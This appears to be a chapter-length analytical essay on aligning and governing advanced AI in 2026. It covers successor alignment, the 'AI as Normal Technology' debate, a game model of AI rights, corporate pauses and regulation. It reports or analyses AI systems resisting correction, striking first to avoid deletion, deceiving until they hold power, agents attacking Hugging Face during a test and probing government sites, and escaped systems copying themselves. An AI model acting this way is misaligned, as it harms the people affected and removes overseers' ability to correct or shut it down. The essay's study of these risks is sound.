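A superintelligence that designed a more capable successor would have to train new weights, so it could not pass on its values by copying itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that leading models already help develop their successors. Chen and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model could align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general index of ability (158 against 156) and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training.

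In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. That set had only about 2,400 examples, while the published training of an older model, Llama 2-Chat, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was close in ability to the early version, which had already had some training in good conduct. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the same kind of score that the researchers reported, so the result may partly reflect skill at that test.

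Small risks could add up over many generations. If each redesign had a 5 per cent chance of changing an important value, and nobody noticed or corrected the change, the value would survive twenty redesigns only 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than ability if the worst failures appear only during tasks that last for days, because each experiment would take longer. There would be no tests for new kinds of failure.

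A well-aligned system would have a reason to prevent such losses, but a misaligned one would have the same reason to protect its values and might resist correction. Soares and colleagues therefore required a corrigible system to preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed. Thornley's agents would not necessarily meet this requirement. If building a different kind of helper were the best way to make paperclips, they might build one that resisted shutdown, although they would not use extra resources to hide it.

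## How institutions could constrain such a system

Training cannot yet reliably keep every AI system within its limits, so people may need other ways to restrain an imperfectly aligned one. Courts can punish its owners, rival companies can offer replacements, whoever owns the computers it runs on can cut off its access to them, and governments can stop anyone from building a stronger system. None of these measures requires the system to share human values, but people must be able to enforce them, and measures that restrain a less capable system may fail against one that has surpassed humans.

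### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a full argument for relying on institutions. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge of them.

"AI as Normal Technology" first argues that a breakthrough in the laboratory does not directly speed up the steps that follow. Companies have to turn the new method into products, people have to decide to use them, and whole industries have to reorganise around them, all of which takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024,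 40 per cent of American adults used AI that generates text or images, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

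The rest of the argument is about power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They say people can prevent a loss of control either by stopping a capable system from gaining much power or by accepting that it will be powerful and trying to align it. They prefer the first. They suggest regular audits, automatic cut-outs, actions that people can reverse, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything without looking. They answer Wiener's worry about speed with the example of a nuclear reactor, where narrow automatic tools handle the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

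Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a paperclip maximiser would get the chance to do much damage. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect lies.

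For the failures that still occur, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and keep working. In the town beside the data centre, that would mean manual controls at the waterworks and a second source of electricity. These would help no matter which AI system failed or why. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning laws that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. If everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw affects everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

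The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore cause a delay of a few months at most, unless governments kept making them harsher. The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later gave up, and the same technology now protects online banking.

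Governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

### The argument after the events of 2026

Derek Thompson accepts that AI is changing the job market slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal, because even developers do not know what a new model will be able to do. Another critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suspects the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

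The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with the essay's argument that slow adoption should give people time to react. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this because they expect the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, to a company that had not chosen to use them. In their reply to Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, though they were writing about human attackers.

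Other parts of the argument look stronger. Better isolation of the agents, an ordinary security measure, might well have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that companies would not want to sell poorly controlled AI, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Persuasion is one way a system without robots could gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not strictly refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test. But a system that raises money from strangers better than professionals do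 could pay for a lot of computing power.

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about what people should do if a system surpasses them. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, because people working with AI would always be at least about as capable as AI alone. They do not look beyond a world in which people still supervise advanced AI. They also concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging competition and making powerful models widely available, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. Their approach is a good way to manage systems that people can still overrule, but it offers much less protection against a system that can defeat its supervisors.

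### Paying AI systems to keep the peace

Under current law, AI companies own their systems and may delete them at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes violent conflict more likely. Suppose a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent. A replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent would be worth more to the owner, who therefore has a reason to switch the first one off. The system can foresee this and has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee that attack have a reason to act even sooner. Threats of punishment, as in Henry Thompson's model of sanctions, add little deterrence if the system already expects to be deleted.

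Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between AI systems and people. An attack by people means deleting, retraining or completely controlling the systems, and an attack by the systems means permanently disempowering people. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Without rights | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
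| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

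The two sides could not escape the conflict by signing a peace treaty, because the loser of a war would have no court in which to enforce it. A legal right not to be deleted would not be reliable either. People would have a reason to withdraw it whenever they wanted to delete a system, so AI systems would expect them to do so. There might also be too little to share in a bargain. The AI side would need more than its payoff of 1,000 from war, and people would need more than their payoff of 3,000 from leaving AI alone. If the most that people could gain by dominating AI were 3,999, no division of that amount would satisfy both.

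Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, a bargain small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trades can continue indefinitely, while an attack ends them. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

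| With rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Both sides now do best by trading with each other, but these payoffs do not guarantee that they will. A side that expects an attack should still attack, because 1,000 is more than nothing. If long-run trade is worth *V* to a side, and *p* is the chance that the other side will trade, then trading is better when:

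*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

If *V* is 10,000, *p* must be above one in six. If *V* is 6,000, *p* must be above one-half, and if *V* is only 5,001, each side must be almost certain that the other will keep the peace. Rights would therefore work best if both sides expected a great deal of trade. A well-known law might also raise *p*. Salib and Goldstein argue that law could help the two sides coordinate on peace even if it could not force them to keep it.

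They leave discounting out of the model and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only for very patient players. For others, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A system would therefore have to value next year at least 80 per cent as much as this year with one trade a day, or 97 per cent as much with one trade a week.

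Research on people provides some evidence that trade can reduce conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But no group in these studies could replace its trading partners with copies of itself.

That difference leads to the main objection, which Salib and Goldstein accept. If people had nothing to offer, the rights would provide no safety, and AI systems would again do best by seizing what people own. For example, if robots will make human work worthless after 500 more trades, peace is worth 1,500 to the system and a successful attack is worth 5,000. Trade in land and materials would postpone the problem only until the systems had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage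 will keep human labour valuable for a long time, but that depends on copies staying expensive.

They also exclude systems strong enough to be sure of overpowering humanity. Their proposal is for a middle period, when AI systems could do great harm but might lose a war. Coerced labour is most plausible in roughly the same period, and contracts would let the systems hire workers peacefully instead of coercing them.

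### Whether AI systems deserve freedom

Matthew Barnett, who asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad, supports legal freedom for advanced AI on moral grounds as well. He argues that a being's right to freedom should depend on the kind of mind it has, not on whether it is biological. He notes that parents accept that their children will grow up, make their own choices and perhaps become powerful, and he sees no good reason to treat an AI system with an equally sophisticated mind differently.

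Barnett asks people to imagine parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. If the child develops a wish of its own, even a harmless one such as collecting paperclips, the parents rewrite its mind. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks many plans for aligning advanced AI are disturbingly similar. He would still give AI systems freedom gradually, because nobody has seen how they would use it, and he would punish violence.

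If he is right, keeping such systems permanently obedient would already be forced labour, with people as the masters. But his argument depends on AI systems having preferences that matter morally, and nobody knows whether they do or will. Copying also weakens the comparison with children. If every copy could vote or claim a minimum income, a system could win an election or bankrupt a state by copying itself. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question of moral status because their proposal requires only that AI systems respond to incentives.

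### Who could enforce the rules of late 2026

No country has given AI systems such rights. Existing rules apply to the companies that build them, and some of the clearest interruptions to AI development in 2026 were the companies' own decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

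In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. This time it set no end date and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

The pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time for safety, but each company could decide for itself when to start again. Companies can also change their promises, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

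Outside examiners could make such promises easier to check. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent examiners permanently on its premises, with the same access to its systems as employees. They would verify its safety measures and report incidents. Gwynne Dyer recounts in a Cyprus Mail column that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "a great idea". The six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack showed that outsiders can learn a lot from a company's records. But examiners who can only report have to rely on managers, governments or the public to act on what they find.

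On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use them. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*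 (July 2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general will then be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter it more than the penalty.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Neither country can use these to compel the other to act. The channel's most obvious use would be in an emergency, for instance if copies of an escaped system were running in both countries and each government suspected the other of an attack.

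All these measures work best before a system surpasses people, because they depend on companies controlling what they build. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but the company cannot withdraw copies it is unable to find.

### Slowing or halting development

If most safeguards work only beforehand, people could try to give themselves more time. On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and warned of a strong chance that everyone could die within two years unless progress slowed. Four days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in more moderate language. He wants companies to improve their models slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Besides the examiners, he calls for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon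 Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes further and would stop before anyone builds AGI. He considers a system uncontrollable if it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these qualities. His plan has four parts:

- Companies measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
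- Governments set a hard limit on it, partly through security features built into the chips.
- Developers of the most dangerous systems are liable for any harm, even if they were careful.
- The most capable systems need strong guarantees of safety before anyone develops or releases them.

The usual objection is that a company or country that slows down will lose to one that does not. A company six months ahead of its rivals can pause for up to six months without falling behind them, so OpenAI's two-week pause may have done little harm to its position. A pause of several years would require its rivals to pause too. Dyer thinks that even an agreement among American companies would be hard to enforce and that including China may be impossible. Two days after Coxon's warning, Trump said that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not win.

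Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is dangerous too. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A country that feared falling behind might start a war or hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, and the winner might lose control of its own superintelligence. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, restraint would harm the United States less than Trump assumes, while an American race might provoke the competition he fears. But China's intentions could change, so the two countries would eventually need a way to check on each other.

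Checking compliance would be difficult because AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note. Aguirre proposes counting the specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1,000 units of computing power to train this year, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After five years it would take about 31 units, so inspectors would have to watch far more data centres. Counting chips could therefore support a pause of a few years, but a permanent ban would need increasingly intrusive inspections.

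Slowing down would also delay whatever good AI could do. Suppose advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a pause delays this by a year. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Aguirre thinks the loss would be smaller than this, because specialised tools could provide much of the medicine without AGI.

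Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Without a sound basis, however, nobody can show that the risk is too small to matter either. Their stronger objection is that restrictions might increase the danger by concentrating AI in a few companies and denying it to people who could use it for defence. If that is right, a pause might not lower the chance of extinction.

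### Keeping AI out of robots

Dyer suggests not giving AI robot bodies that can manipulate the physical world. This limit might still help after a system had become more intelligent than people, because people could always unplug it and it could not plug itself back in. He admits that such a system could still poison a water supply or design a plague.

To shut down a self-reproducing superintelligence, people would have to find every copy and be able to manage without the system. It could also pay or persuade someone to restore its power. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build capable robots, so a ban on such robots would be as hard to maintain as a limit on computing power.

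A successful ban would preserve the protection people get from being needed, but it would also prolong the period in which the system could gain by forcing them to work.
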